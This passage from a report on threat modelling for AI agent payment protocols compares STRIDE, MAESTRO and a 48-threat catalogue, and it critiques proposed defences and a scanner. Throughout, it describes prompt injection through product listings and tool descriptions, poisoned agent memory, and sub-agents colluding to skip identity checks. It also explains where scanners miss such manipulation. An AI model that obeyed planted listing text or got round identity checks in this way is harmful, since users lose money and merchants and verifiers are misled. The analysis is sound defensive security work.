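| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A merchant denies calling the credential provider, and the platform's log doesn't identify the caller |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | A debug log exposes the signed mandates |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of false requests blocks the credential provider until the sale ends |
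| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that a role doesn't include | A merchant calls a function reserved for the credential provider's side |

Agent coercion fits poorly into these classes. When text planted in a product description leads the agent to buy the worst approved camera for $49, the merchant hasn't impersonated anyone or changed anyone else's data, because it wrote the description itself. The merchant's influence over the user's money could count as elevation of privilege, but that class normally covers access the system should have refused, and the agent was supposed to read the description.

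In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) recommends STRIDE as a starting point but finds that it doesn't cover poisoned training data, attacks on machine-learning models or the effects of several agents interacting. Huang finds similar gaps in five other established frameworks, including LINDDUN, which focuses on privacy.

### MAESTRO and its seven layers

Huang proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) to fill those gaps. It divides an agent system into seven layers. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for attacks that start in one layer and do damage in another.

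| Layer | What it contains | A threat to the camera purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Doctored training data makes the model favour one brand |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, memory and retrieved documents | A false note in memory lists a fraudulent shop as the user's regular supplier |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that turns a model into an agent | An injected instruction sends the buying sub-agent to another shop |
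| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Malware copies the agent key from the server |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An intruder deletes the log entry for a second purchase |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply across the other layers | The agent accepts a bad argument for skipping an identity check |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Other agents, marketplaces and registries | A false registry entry leads the agent to a fake camera shop |

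MAESTRO makes analysts look at places that STRIDE users might overlook, such as the agent's memory. But its layers overlap. A hostile product listing can arrive from a merchant's agent (layer 7), enter a database (layer 2), mislead the model (layer 1) and redirect a sub-agent (layer 3). Two analysts could assign this attack to different layers, so the number of threats in a layer doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous that layer is.

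### The Cloud Security Alliance's six threats

*Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* (Huang and Huang, 2025) applies both frameworks to AP2. Ken Huang, who proposed MAESTRO, wrote it with Jerry Huang of the investment firm Kleiner Perkins. The Cloud Security Alliance published the analysis on its blog on 6 October 2025, less than three weeks after Google announced AP2, so it covers version 0.1, with its Intent and Cart Mandates.

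The STRIDE part contains one threat for each class.

| Class | Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Main defences proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone forges a mandate's signature | High | Low | Certificate checks, keys in secure hardware |
| Tampering | Someone alters a mandate in transit | High | Medium | TLS encryption, checksums |
| Information disclosure | Personal or payment data leaks | High | Low | Encryption, minimal sharing |
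| Denial of service | Someone floods agents with bad mandates | Medium | High | Limits on request rates, verifiable registries |
| Elevation of privilege | An agent hijacks another role | High | Medium | Lists of approved agents, agent login |
| Repudiation | A user denies signing a mandate | Medium | Low | Signatures, audit logs |

Huang and Huang explain most of their likelihood ratings in a few words, and later findings undermine some of them. They rate spoofing as unlikely because the cryptography is strong, but Louck found a certificate fault in AP2's Python sample that lets an attacker bypass it. They rate data leaks as unlikely because AP2 separates the roles, but Louck found a leak in AP2's sample code, and Debi and colleagues found one in their own system.

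The tampering row also conflicts with the model's assumptions. Huang and Huang assume encrypted connections between agents, yet they rate tampering in transit as moderately likely because of attacks on those connections. If someone altered a signed mandate, a verifier that checked the signature would reject it, so the attacker would usually block the purchase without gaining any money.

The table doesn't include replay. An analyst could put it under spoofing, because the thief presents someone else's approval, but the spoofing row covers only forged signatures.

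### Piecing together "agent coercion"

The article's abstract names "mandate spoofing" and "agent coercion" as vulnerabilities in AP2. Spoofing is the first row of the STRIDE table. Huang and Huang never define agent coercion or use the term again, so readers must infer its meaning from the threats listed under MAESTRO.

| Layer | Threats listed for AP2 | Defences proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hostile fine-tuning biases the agent towards malicious merchants | Training on hostile examples |
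| 2 | False records of past carts distort what the agent thinks the user wants | Checks on retrieved data, a separate database for each role |
| 3 | Prompt injection redirects sub-agents, or sub-agents cooperate to avoid identity checks | Isolated execution, checks on the user's device |
| 4 | Attackers reroute Payment Mandates to a fake card issuer | Divided networks, read-only software containers |
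| 5 | False alarms overwhelm human reviewers, or altered logs hide fraud | Automated analysis of alarms, decentralised logs |
| 6 | A compromised agent reinterprets the rules on identity checks | Formal checks of policies, limits enforced while the agent runs |
| 7 | Fake merchants, manipulated reputation scores, intercepted tool calls, colluding agents | Verifiable agent identities, no automatic trust between agents |

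Coercion mostly corresponds to threats in layers 3, 6 and 7. An attacker can give the agent new instructions, change how it interprets a rule, or mislead it about the other parties. The false records in layer 2 can have the same effect.

The missing definition matters because the article gives no likelihood for coercion. Some models in Louck's later test almost always chose the attacker's payment address, so a company that ranked its risks using only the STRIDE table would overlook one of the largest. The abstract's main proposals, hardware-backed keys and lists of approved agents, wouldn't help much because a coerced agent signs with its genuine key and is already on the approved list.

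### A fraud estimate with no method

Huang and Huang report a simulation of 10,000 transactions in which the fraud rate was 2.1% with conventional programming interfaces and 1.15% with AP2. They don't describe the simulated attacks, how often each occurred or how AP2 stopped them, and their only reference is Google's AP2 page. A simulation's results depend on such assumptions, so these figures provide no usable evidence that AP2 reduces fraud.

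The reductions by category don't add up to the total reduction either. Fraud from tampering falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and fraud in a category labelled "HiArch", which the article doesn't explain, falls from 0.3% to 0.02%. Together these reductions come to 0.73 percentage points, but the total fell by 0.95.

The article also assigns severity scores of 5.8 to the Cart Mandate and 7.2 to the Intent Mandate on CVSS, a ten-point scale for rating particular software flaws. Huang and Huang don't identify a flaw behind either score. The higher score for the Intent Mandate is plausible, since that mandate lets the agent buy while the user is away, but the analysis isn't precise enough to support scores with decimals.

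### Fixes that don't stop the attack

To prevent tampering, Huang and Huang propose adding a checksum to each message between agents. The sender hashes the message and attaches the result, and the recipient hashes the message again and compares. This fails against a deliberate attacker:

1. The merchant's agent sends a price of $45 with its checksum.
2. An attacker on the connection changes the price to $450.
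3. The attacker hashes the altered message and replaces the old checksum.
4. The recipient calculates the same hash as the attacker and accepts the message.

A plain checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who changes a message can also recompute its checksum. Catching deliberate changes requires a secret that the attacker lacks. The sender can sign the message with a private key or use a keyed hash with a secret shared with the recipient. AP2's mandates are already signed, and TLS protects other messages in transit, so the proposed checksum adds very little.

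The code offered as a defence against prompt injection removes HTML tags, the formatting codes that web pages put in angle brackets, so an instruction in plain English passes through unchanged. A comment in the code describes the filter as basic and suggests improving it. But the filter also checks the wrong text. It processes what the user types, while a shopping agent mostly encounters hostile instructions in product listings and tool results.

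Two other fixes have similar problems. The code meant to stop forged mandates checks the merchant's signature on a Cart Mandate, which confirms the shop's offer but not the user's approval. Another rule lets purchases of 100 or more skip an extra identity check if the agent is trusted. A trusted agent can still read a hostile listing, so the exemption removes a safeguard from agents that an attacker has good reason to target.

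### What was useful in the analysis

Despite these faults, Huang and Huang identified early that AP2 faces threats from manipulated agents as well as forged signatures. Researchers later demonstrated several of the attacks on Huang and Huang's list. Debi and colleagues got an agent to favour a malicious merchant's product, and Aviv and colleagues led an agent to a fake merchant. Aviv and colleagues also used MAESTRO to compile a much longer catalogue of AP2 threats.

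Much of Huang and Huang's practical advice is sound. They recommend keeping signing keys in secure hardware, replacing them every 90 days, verifying the merchant's signature before a purchase and asking for extra proof of identity when the risk is high. They also recommend short lifetimes, such as 24 hours, for mandates that the agent uses when the user is absent.

Huang and Huang suggest storing mandates in tamper-proof records, but storing hashes of them is safer than storing complete copies. They also suggest requiring several agents to agree before an expensive purchase. This would catch some errors, but agents that run on the same model and read the same hostile listing could all make the same mistake.

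### AP2's own list of threats

AP2's threat list has eight entries under five headings: manipulated checkout, manipulated payment, theft of payment credentials, manipulated discovery and double spending. It differs from the Cloud Security Alliance analysis in what it covers and how specific it is.

| Subject | Huang and Huang | AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Outsiders and compromised agents | Outsiders, plus every agent and language model |
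| Ratings | Impact and likelihood in the STRIDE table | None |
| Reused or mismatched mandates | No entry | Five of the eight entries |
| Prompt injection | A threat to prevent | An attack that will sometimes succeed |
| Denial of service | Included | No entry |
| Theft of signing keys | Hardware protection | No entry |
| A hijacked approval screen | No entry | No entry |
| Type of defence | Mostly general security measures | Specific fields and checks |

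AP2's approach is easier to test. An engineer can give a credential provider a closed mandate with the wrong `sd_hash` and check whether the provider rejects it, but no comparable test exists for a general instruction to avoid automatic trust between agents. Assuming that injections will sometimes succeed, as AP2 does, is also safer than relying on a filter to stop them.

The list mostly covers what happens after the user approves a mandate. It has no entry for malware that covers the approval screen or for an agent that drafts an $80 limit after the user asked for $50. AP2 requires a trusted surface, but the list doesn't include ways that surface might fail.

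One of AP2's defences doesn't quite match its threat. The threat is an attacker who steals a payment token after the credential provider has released it, but the defence is a rule about when the provider may release the token, which can't protect one that has already been stolen. The useful protection comes later, when the payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the current checkout.

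AP2 also considers privacy, though the STRIDE table covers it only briefly. The trusted surface hides the names of other approved shops and may add decoy hashes, so that a camera shop that sees its own entry can't count how many competitors the user also approved.

### How Verifiable Intent links a card to an agent

AP2 allows more than one way to establish that a signature represents the user. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, uses one method, a chain from the card provider to the user and then to the agent. The chain has up to three layers, according to *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), Mastercard's overview of the draft specification. Verifiable Intent uses the same SD-JWT format as AP2.

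| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains in the camera purchase | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's email address, the card's last four digits and the public key of the user's device | 1 year |
| 2, user present | User's device | The finished checkout and payment of $45 | 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | User's device | The $50 limit, the approved shops and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
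| 3, user absent only | Agent | One record of the payment for the card network and one of the checkout for the merchant | 5 minutes |

For the overnight purchase, the card network first checks the credential provider's signature, which connects the card to the user's device key. The network uses that key to verify the user's limits, then uses the agent key named in those limits to verify the payment. The merchant follows the same chain to verify the checkout. As in AP2, the two final records share a hash, which links the $45 payment to the camera.

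If the user is present, layer 2 doesn't name an agent key and there is no layer 3. The agent only forwards what the user signed, so a compromised agent has no authority to sign a purchase itself.

Layer 1 helps prevent verifiers from accepting a key for the wrong party. A criminal can create a key and sign a mandate in the user's name, but can't produce the credential provider's statement that the key belongs to that user's card. This protection depends on verifiers checking the provider's signature against a trusted list.

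The lifetimes involve a trade-off. A thief who copies a final record has about five minutes to use it, whereas closed mandates in AP2 don't have to include an expiry time. But a thief who steals the agent key and the user's signed limits may have between a day and a month to create new records, compared with an hour in AP2's samples.

Verifiable Intent lets verifiers enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but it can't establish that the agent made a good choice. A product's name, brand, colour and size are descriptive fields that provide context, so a verifier need not reject a pink camera for its colour if the user asked for a black one. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's technology chief, describes Verifiable Intent as evidence of "what the user actually approved", a more modest claim than calling it evidence of what the user wanted.

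Mastercard puts the security analysis in a separate document, which covers threats, defences against particular attacks and key management. The overview sorts risks by who bears them. Users may lose money to an agent that overspends, merchants may have to refund disputed sales, and agent companies may face liability without proof that they had permission. This list helps explain why each party would want evidence, but doesn't identify who might attack the chain or how.

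The specification also excludes several matters that affect security, including how keys reach devices, how credential providers enrol and how companies resolve disputes. If a criminal persuaded a card provider to register the criminal's phone for someone else's card, the provider would issue a genuine layer 1 record and the rest of the chain would verify. The provider is responsible for preventing this through its own identity checks.

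### The FIDO Alliance takes over

The FIDO Alliance is the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys on a user's device. In its announcement of 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) accepted AP2 from Google and Verifiable Intent from Mastercard as starting points for new specifications. It divided the work between two groups:

- The Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group covers how users delegate actions to agents and how services recognise those agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it.
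- The Payments Technical Working Group is developing the specifications for purchases by agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair it.

Kaushik describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates permissions between the parties and Verifiable Intent as the one that provides evidence of them. The two overlap considerably, since both use signed limits, agent keys and a hash that links payment to checkout. The payments group will have to reconcile details such as their different lifetimes, or verifiers could interpret the same permission differently.

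The announcement's three aims imply a rough threat model. Users should have a phishing-resistant way to authorise agents, services should be able to tell legitimate agents from impostors, and agents should stay within limits the user controls. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* adds that users should be able to revoke an agent's access. Neither document lists particular attacks or defences.

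Phishing-resistant approval, such as a passkey, would help against fake approval prompts. A passkey works only with the website or app that registered it, so a criminal's imitation can't collect a signature that the real one would accept. A passkey wouldn't help a user who approves too high a limit on the genuine screen.

Certification may be the most useful part of FIDO's plans. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, argues that standards alone "are not enough" and that companies need to show they have implemented them correctly. Louck's findings support him, since AP2's two official samples checked callers differently and neither enforced payee limits. A certification test could send credential providers a payment to an unapproved shop and fail any that accepted it. FIDO would first need a finished specification that defines the correct result.

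### EMVCo's shared record of permissions

Verifiable Intent can prove what a user authorised, but a signed record doesn't update itself after each purchase. The Intent Services in EMVCo's draft framework are meant to keep that record current. PYMNTS illustrates the problem with an agent that is allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. Its first three purchases could be within the budget and the fourth could exceed it, even though the payment credential is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

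A shared record could also expose an agent that splits its purchases between two credential providers, because each provider could see that the agent had already used the mandate. To stop simultaneous purchases, the service would have to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible operation.

Such a service would also create risks, because it would collect information about people's purchases from several companies, and an outage could leave verifiers unable to check a budget. EMVCo's framework includes authorised retrieval of this data, so access control will be an important part of any final specification.

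EMVCo may later add ways to identify an agent and to mark a transaction as agent-initiated. These would help a bank choose suitable fraud checks, but a coerced agent would still be correctly identified, and its transactions correctly marked. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force, warns that the number of competing standards and protocols could fragment the market. Public review of the framework closed on 30 September, and two days later PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described Intent Services as a proposal.

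### Drafts and finished standards

An individual draft submitted to the IETF also lists security risks for agents that act on a stated goal. One risk is that a system accepts a goal from a forged or unauthorised source, which resembles mandate spoofing. Another is "intent drift", in which constraints weaken as a request passes from one agent to the next. For example, the camera buyer's limit rose from $50 to $80 after a merchant's talk of headroom.

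W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* covers social and technical threats to digital credentials in general. W3C's Security Interest Group has endorsed it, but W3C itself, the main standards body for the web, has not. EMVCo has drafted a format for digital payment credentials that could help establish who is paying by card.

These documents have very different standing, and companies sometimes obscure the difference. For example, Google called Verifiable Intent a standard when it announced the donation to FIDO, but Mastercard labels the specification a version 0.1 draft.

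| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Huang and Huang's analysis of AP2 | Blog post |
| AP2 0.2 | Published protocol, and a starting point for FIDO's specifications |
| Verifiable Intent 0.1 | Draft specification, also a starting point for FIDO's work |
| EMVCo's framework for agent payments | Draft that went out for public comment |
| EMVCo's digital payment credential | Draft that went out for public comment |
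| IETF document on agents' goals | Individual draft |
| W3C threat model for credentials | Draft note from an interest group |

AP2 and Verifiable Intent use finished standards for some of their components. The IETF's RFC 9901 defines the SD-JWT format, and RFC 7800 defines how a signed record identifies the key its holder must use. Neither standard covers spending limits, so a company can follow both correctly and still accept three $50 payments under one mandate.

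## A catalogue of 48 threats and how it was scored and tested

AP2's documentation lists eight threats. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues published a catalogue of 48, which is the source of the T-numbers attached to many of the attacks described so far. They scored every threat, built a scanner that searches an AP2 system for these threats, and tested the catalogue, the scores and the scanner.

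### Phases, designs and attackers

The catalogue follows a purchase through five phases:

1. The parties set up their identities, keys and addresses.
2. The agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs the checkout.
3. The user, or the agent acting under an open mandate, signs the mandates.
4. The verifiers check the mandates and the payment goes through.
5. The parties keep the mandates and receipts as evidence.

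This is the order when the user is present. In the overnight camera purchase, the user signs the open mandates before there is a cart, so part of phase 3 comes before phase 2.

AP2 lets implementers arrange agents and tool servers as they like, and a threat may exist in one arrangement but not in another. Aviv and colleagues define five designs.

| Design | Arrangement | What it adds for an attacker |
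|---|---|---|
| A1 | One shopping agent deals with one merchant's agent | Messages from the merchant's side |
| A2 | Each side also has its own tool server | Poisoned tool descriptions and results |
| A3 | Each side's agent consists of several smaller agents | One sub-agent can mislead another |
| A4 | A marketplace fronts for many sellers | The real seller is hidden behind the marketplace's name |
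| A5 | Both sides use the same tool server | One compromised server reaches both agents |

A design counts as separate only if it exposes at least one threat that no previously defined design does. A marketplace with a shared tool server is therefore a combination of A4 and A5. Combining designs can still allow attacks that neither allows alone. For example, the attack that raised the camera buyer's limit from $50 to $80 needed both sub-agents and a tool server.

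The threat model has four kinds of attacker: users, merchants, the developers and operators of AP2 software, and outsiders. It includes users because they may, for example, deny a purchase they approved. It does not count agents as attackers because it attributes intent only to people and organisations. It treats a hijacked agent as an attack surface, a place where an attacker can interfere, so the analyst has to work out who hijacked it and what access they needed. This approach suits deliberate attacks better than an agent's own mistakes, though the catalogue includes an agent that fills in missing limits by itself (T-6).

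There are eleven attack surfaces. Seven are programs or services:

- the trusted surface
- the shopping agent
- the merchant's agent
- the merchant's other systems
- the credential provider
- the payment processor
- the registry where agents find one another

Two more are the channels for messages between agents and for tool calls. The last two are the signed records and the outside information that agents read, such as product catalogues.

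Each threat combines an attacker, an attack surface, a capability, a design and a goal. In one, for instance, a fraudster who controls a shopping agent falsifies the risk data sent with a Payment Mandate to get an unauthorised payment through.

### Five families of threat

Aviv and colleagues group the threats by what the attacker corrupts first.

| Family | Threats | What the attacker corrupts | Example |
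|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | The information behind a mandate, or its meaning | A tool description contains hostile instructions (T-2) |
| Authority spoofing | 9 | The link between a signature and the party responsible | A verifier leaves no proof that it checked a mandate (T-16) |
| Supply-chain and trust-root subversion | 13 | The software, addresses and identities that the parties trust | Someone substitutes a different language model (T-22) |
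| State-binding failures | 9 | The link between what the user authorised and what happens | The cart changes after the user reviews it but before signing (T-32) |
| Accountability failures | 7 | The record of who did what | A marketplace's name hides the seller that set the terms (T-43) |

Agent coercion falls mainly under semantic manipulation, and mandate spoofing falls mainly under authority spoofing. Replay is a state-binding failure. An attack can belong to several families. For example, a poisoned result from a shared tool server can mislead one agent and leak another agent's data, but it counts once, as semantic manipulation, because the poisoned text is what first turns the mandate away from the user's intent.

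The number of threats in a family is a poor guide to its danger, because it depends on how finely the analysts divided the attacks. Theft of a signing key is a single entry (T-10), although the consequences are very different depending on whether the key belongs to a user, an agent or a merchant. The origin of software and models, by contrast, is split into six entries.

### What the scores leave out

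Aviv and colleagues assume that the cryptography holds, so they do not score forgery, and their ranking is not evidence of how likely it is. The catalogue does cover stolen keys, badly generated keys, and stored signatures that may become breakable over time.

They also assume that implementations follow AP2's rules for cryptography and message formats. Louck's findings cast doubt on this assumption, since AP2's own Python sample could accept a mandate signed under an attacker's certificate. The study's scope isn't entirely clear either, because it still includes failures of key binding and constraint enforcement. A company that uses the catalogue should test for ordinary coding errors separately.

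### Calculating a score

The scores use version 0.5 of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), published by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP intends AIVSS scores to be one input when a company decides which risks to deal with first, or whether to restrict or withdraw an agent.

A score has two main ingredients. One is the flaw's CVSS score out of ten, which reflects how hard an attack is and how much harm it does. The other is a sum of ten factors that can make an attack on an AI agent worse. Each factor counts as 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The formula averages the two ingredients and applies two multipliers:

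`AIVSS = (CVSS + agent factors) ÷ 2 × maturity × mitigation`

The maturity multiplier is 0.97, because the attacks were demonstrations and nobody had observed them in live systems. The mitigation multiplier is 1, which assumes no defences. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and anything above that is Critical.

The table works through two threats, poisoned context (T-1) and replay (T-31).

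| | Poisoned context | Replay, one agent | Replay, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tool use | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory use | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Changing identity | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction between agents | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unpredictable output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning towards a goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Awareness of context | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
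| Opacity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum of agent factors** | **6.5** | **4.0** | **5.0** |
| **CVSS** | **8.3** | **8.9** | **8.9** |
| **AIVSS** | **7.2 (High)** | **6.3 (Medium)** | **6.7 (Medium)** |

For poisoned context, the average of 8.3 and 6.5 is 7.4, and multiplying by 0.97 gives 7.2. Replay scores higher with several agents because they can use the same authorisation at the same time, whereas a single agent has to reuse it step by step.

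Replay has the higher CVSS score, 8.9 against 8.3, but ranks lower overall because it depends less on the agent. Under the formula, a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no agent factors would get just under 5, so an entirely conventional attack can never rank as High, however much money is stolen. Replay by one agent couldn't either, because with its agent factors at 4.0, even a CVSS score of 10 would give only 6.8. The High band therefore contains threats that are both serious and closely tied to AI agents, which are not necessarily a credential provider's largest likely losses.

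Small differences in judgement can also move a threat between bands. If a rater lowered one of the factors for poisoned context by half a point, that threat's score would fall to 6.9, which is Medium. If the maturity multiplier were 1 instead of 0.97, the score for replay by several agents would reach 7.0, which is High.

### The eight High threats

Eight threats reach the High band in at least one design.

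| Threat | What happens | Family | Design used to demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 | Hostile text influences the agent before a mandate is signed | Semantic manipulation | A2 and A3 combined |
| T-4 | A tool's false or missing values end up in a mandate | Semantic manipulation | A2 and A3 combined |
| T-15 | A caller uses functions reserved for another role | Authority spoofing | A5 |
| T-23 | An update weakens a sub-agent's instructions | Supply chain | A2 and A3 combined |
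| T-27 | A look-alike address moves the purchase to AP2 0.1 | Supply chain | A1 or any other |
| T-29 | A look-alike tool receives another server's requests | Supply chain | A5 |
| T-34 | A fraudster supplies false risk data | State binding | A1 or any other |
| T-42 | A shared credential provider gives one merchant another's token | Accountability | A4 |

Aviv and colleagues covered all eight in five demonstrations on their own test system, including the $80 camera and the look-alike price tool. The demonstrations show that each attack can work on a system with the weakness it exploits. They can't show how common those weaknesses will be, because there was no complete public deployment to examine.

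The two threats that need no tool servers, marketplace or sub-agents are probably the best place for most companies to start. A firm with a simple shopping agent can ignore the threat of look-alike tools, but it still has to match addresses exactly and reject risk data from unverified sources.

### A comparison with a STRIDE-based tool

To test whether another method would produce the same list, Aviv and colleagues used STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to do a STRIDE analysis. They ran it once for each design, giving it a description of AP2 but none of the catalogue's entries. It produced 124 threat scenarios, which a second language model compared with the catalogue.

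| Family | Fully matched | Partly matched | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Authority spoofing | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| State binding | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountability | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **19** | **13** | **16** |

The tool found 32 of the 48 threats at least in part. All 124 scenarios matched threats in the catalogue, so it found no new ones. It did best on authority spoofing, matching eight of nine threats, and worst on accountability, matching three of seven, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six classes.

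Two outside specialists reviewed the 16 missed threats and, after settling one disagreement, accepted them all as valid and distinct from the threats the tool had found. This is reasonable evidence that the catalogue adds something to a general-purpose analysis. However, the count of 32 matched threats may be too low, because the researchers checked the matches the second model reported but not the threats it labelled as unmatched, and the outside specialists weren't asked to search the tool's output for matches. With only one run for each design, the researchers also couldn't measure how much the results would vary.

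The tool found no new threats, but this is weaker evidence that the catalogue is complete. The tool worked from the same description of AP2's phases and security properties, so it could have missed the same threats as the catalogue. For example, none of the 48 entries covers an agent that wears the user down with repeated approval requests.

### Eight people repeat the scoring

One person assigned the published scores. To see whether others would agree, Aviv and colleagues recruited eight raters, four from universities and four from industry. Each rater assessed 15 threats from a sample of 25, filling in 11 CVSS measures and the ten agent factors for each. The researchers then calculated the scores, so raters never chose a severity band directly.

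The raters' answers gave the original band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%), and pairs of raters chose the same band about 92% of the time. The pairwise figure is not corrected for chance, and raters will often agree by chance when there are only a few bands and most threats belong in one of them. Two statistics that do correct for chance, both with 1 as perfect agreement, gave different results. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98 (95% interval 0.96 to 1.00), while Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 (0.52 to 0.98). AC2 was well above the threshold of 0.61 that the researchers had set for it, but the interval for alpha extends below that value.

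People who follow the instructions therefore usually reach the same band, which is useful for a company that wants to score its own system. But all eight raters used the same formula, so if it gives replay too low a score, they will too, even when they apply it correctly. Raters can also agree on a band while giving different scores, since the Medium band alone covers almost three points.

### The scanner and what it missed

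The scanner first works out which design a system uses and discards threats that don't apply. It then looks for the rest in three ways. Ordinary code inspects the source and configuration files. A language model compares the formats that different roles use for the same transaction to catch mismatches, such as when the shopping agent signs one thing and the credential provider checks another. A language model also runs fixed attacks against a temporary copy of the agent.

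Aviv and colleagues tested the scanner on their own system, where they knew which threats were present. Recall is the share of those threats that the scanner found.

| Design | Threats present | Found | Recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | Poisoned tool descriptions (T-2) |
| A3 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | Poisoned context (T-1), misleading chains of sub-agents (T-9) |
| A4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | Gradual weakening of the agent's instructions (T-3) |
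| A5 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | None |

Each design has so few threats that the differences in recall mean little; one more detection would have raised A4 from 0.50 to 1.00. The four misses are more informative because all were cases of semantic manipulation. The scanner found all nine cases from the other families but only five of the nine semantic ones, so it was least reliable at detecting the ways an attacker could steer the agent.

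Each method found something the other two missed, which supports using all three. Inspecting code and configuration detected 10 of the 18 cases by itself. Simulated attacks detected only one of the nine semantic cases, a tool call made at the wrong time (T-5), although Aviv and colleagues argue that weaknesses in a model's reasoning call for such attacks. The scanner may have missed the other eight because it can attack only where somebody has written a suitable attack, so a clean report doesn't prove that a company's agent resists manipulation.

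The test omitted design A1 and two of the eight High threats, the weakened sub-agent and the shared credential provider. It also didn't measure false alarms, so a scanner that reported every possible threat would have had perfect recall, even though developers would soon have stopped reading its reports. Google's sample code would be a good next test, because Louck has already described 14 faults in it that the scanner's developers didn't plant.

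### What a formal proof can establish

Testing can miss an attack that nobody thought to try. Formal verification avoids this by proving that a property holds in every possible run of a mathematical model. One widely used program for this is the Tamarin prover. The analyst gives it a model of the protocol, a simplified model of the cryptography and the properties to check. For AP2, one property might be:

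`if a credential provider accepts a payment for a checkout, the user earlier approved that checkout or limits that cover it`

Another might be that no approval leads to more payments than the user allowed.

Tamarin normally assumes that an attacker controls the whole network and that nobody can break encryption without the key. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which uses Tamarin to check a protocol for verifying client software, explains that if a property fails, the tool produces the sequence of steps that breaks it. In a model where the credential provider doesn't count payments, one such sequence would be the purchase of three cameras under one mandate. No program can settle every question of this kind, so Tamarin may run indefinitely without finding either a proof or an attack, according to *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), a study of ways to speed it up.

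*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) applies Tamarin to four agent payment protocols, including AP2 and x402. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and uses proof for a narrower problem, establishing everything that someone holding a wallet's signature could do with it.

In the paper's example, a buyer lets an agent pay a coffee shop up to $25 by Friday. The wallet signs a "permit", which lets the shop withdraw up to $25 in stablecoins. The shop, amount, currency and deadline on the screen all match the buyer's instructions. But the deadline limits only when someone can submit the permit to the blockchain. Once someone submits it, the shop's permission to withdraw has no end date, so a thief who steals the shop's key a month later could still send the $25 to any address.

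You et al. proved that a signature can comply with a mandate that has a fixed set of payees, a spending cap and an expiry date only if the signature itself restricts who gets paid, how much, and when. They wrote a program, Closure, that works out the widest set of payments a signature could allow and refuses to sign if any of them falls outside the mandate. Closure does not rely on contract code it doesn't recognise to limit payments.

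In a test on 2,130 generated signing requests, Closure rejected all 1,680 that would have allowed a forbidden payment and accepted the other 450. Of the dangerous requests, 265 passed both a check of the displayed fields and expiry date and a check against a list of approved addresses.

In another test, an automated search program that generated its own attack sequences found a forbidden payment for 49 of 56 dangerous requests. It missed the other seven mainly because they required a precise time or amount, such as acting within a single second at the edge of the permitted period. A proof covers those cases as well, but Closure's guarantee holds only if contracts behave as their code specifies, the list of trusted contracts is accurate, and the wallet has the right mandate to begin with.

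### Proofs and the agent's decision

Aviv and colleagues object that an analysis in Tamarin or the similar tool ProVerif can miss the attacks they demonstrated if it models only the signed records. In the $80 camera purchase, the merchant's text affected the mandate before anyone signed it. A model that began with the signed mandate would show that the user approved $80 and that $80 was paid, so the proof would succeed.

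*SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes the same problem as the three-camera example, in which each payment can satisfy the rules but the total can exceed what the user intended. A prover can catch this if the analyst includes a cumulative limit among the properties to check. Otherwise, the proof will be correct for each payment, but the user can still lose more than they intended.

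The objection is right about what such models omit, but the proofs can still be useful against a manipulated agent. An analyst can treat the agent as an attacker that may sign anything its key allows, as AP2's threat list does. A proof then covers every bad decision the agent could make, however the language model reached it. The analyst could also start the model earlier, with the user typing a $50 limit into the trusted surface, and prove that the surface never signs a higher one. That would cover the decisive step in the $80 attack.

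Some wishes, such as "a camera that is comfortable for small hands", can't be written as a formula the way "at most $50" can, so no prover can establish that the agent chose well.

Aviv and colleagues propose that protocols link the signed records to the information the agent used, such as tool results and earlier versions of the cart, or refuse purchases that lack this link. Louck, Dvir and Stulman made a similar proposal in September 2026, according to You and colleagues, after showing that an agent can manipulate a cart within the limits a user has approved. Such a link could reveal that the $80 limit came from the merchant's catalogue rather than the user. It would help less against an invented battery life, because the record would show only that the agent had read the claim.

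## Disputes over purchases made under a valid mandate

Some bad purchases will go through even with good preventive checks. A bank, a card network or a court then has to decide who pays, with the mandates as evidence.

### Two mandates and two receipts

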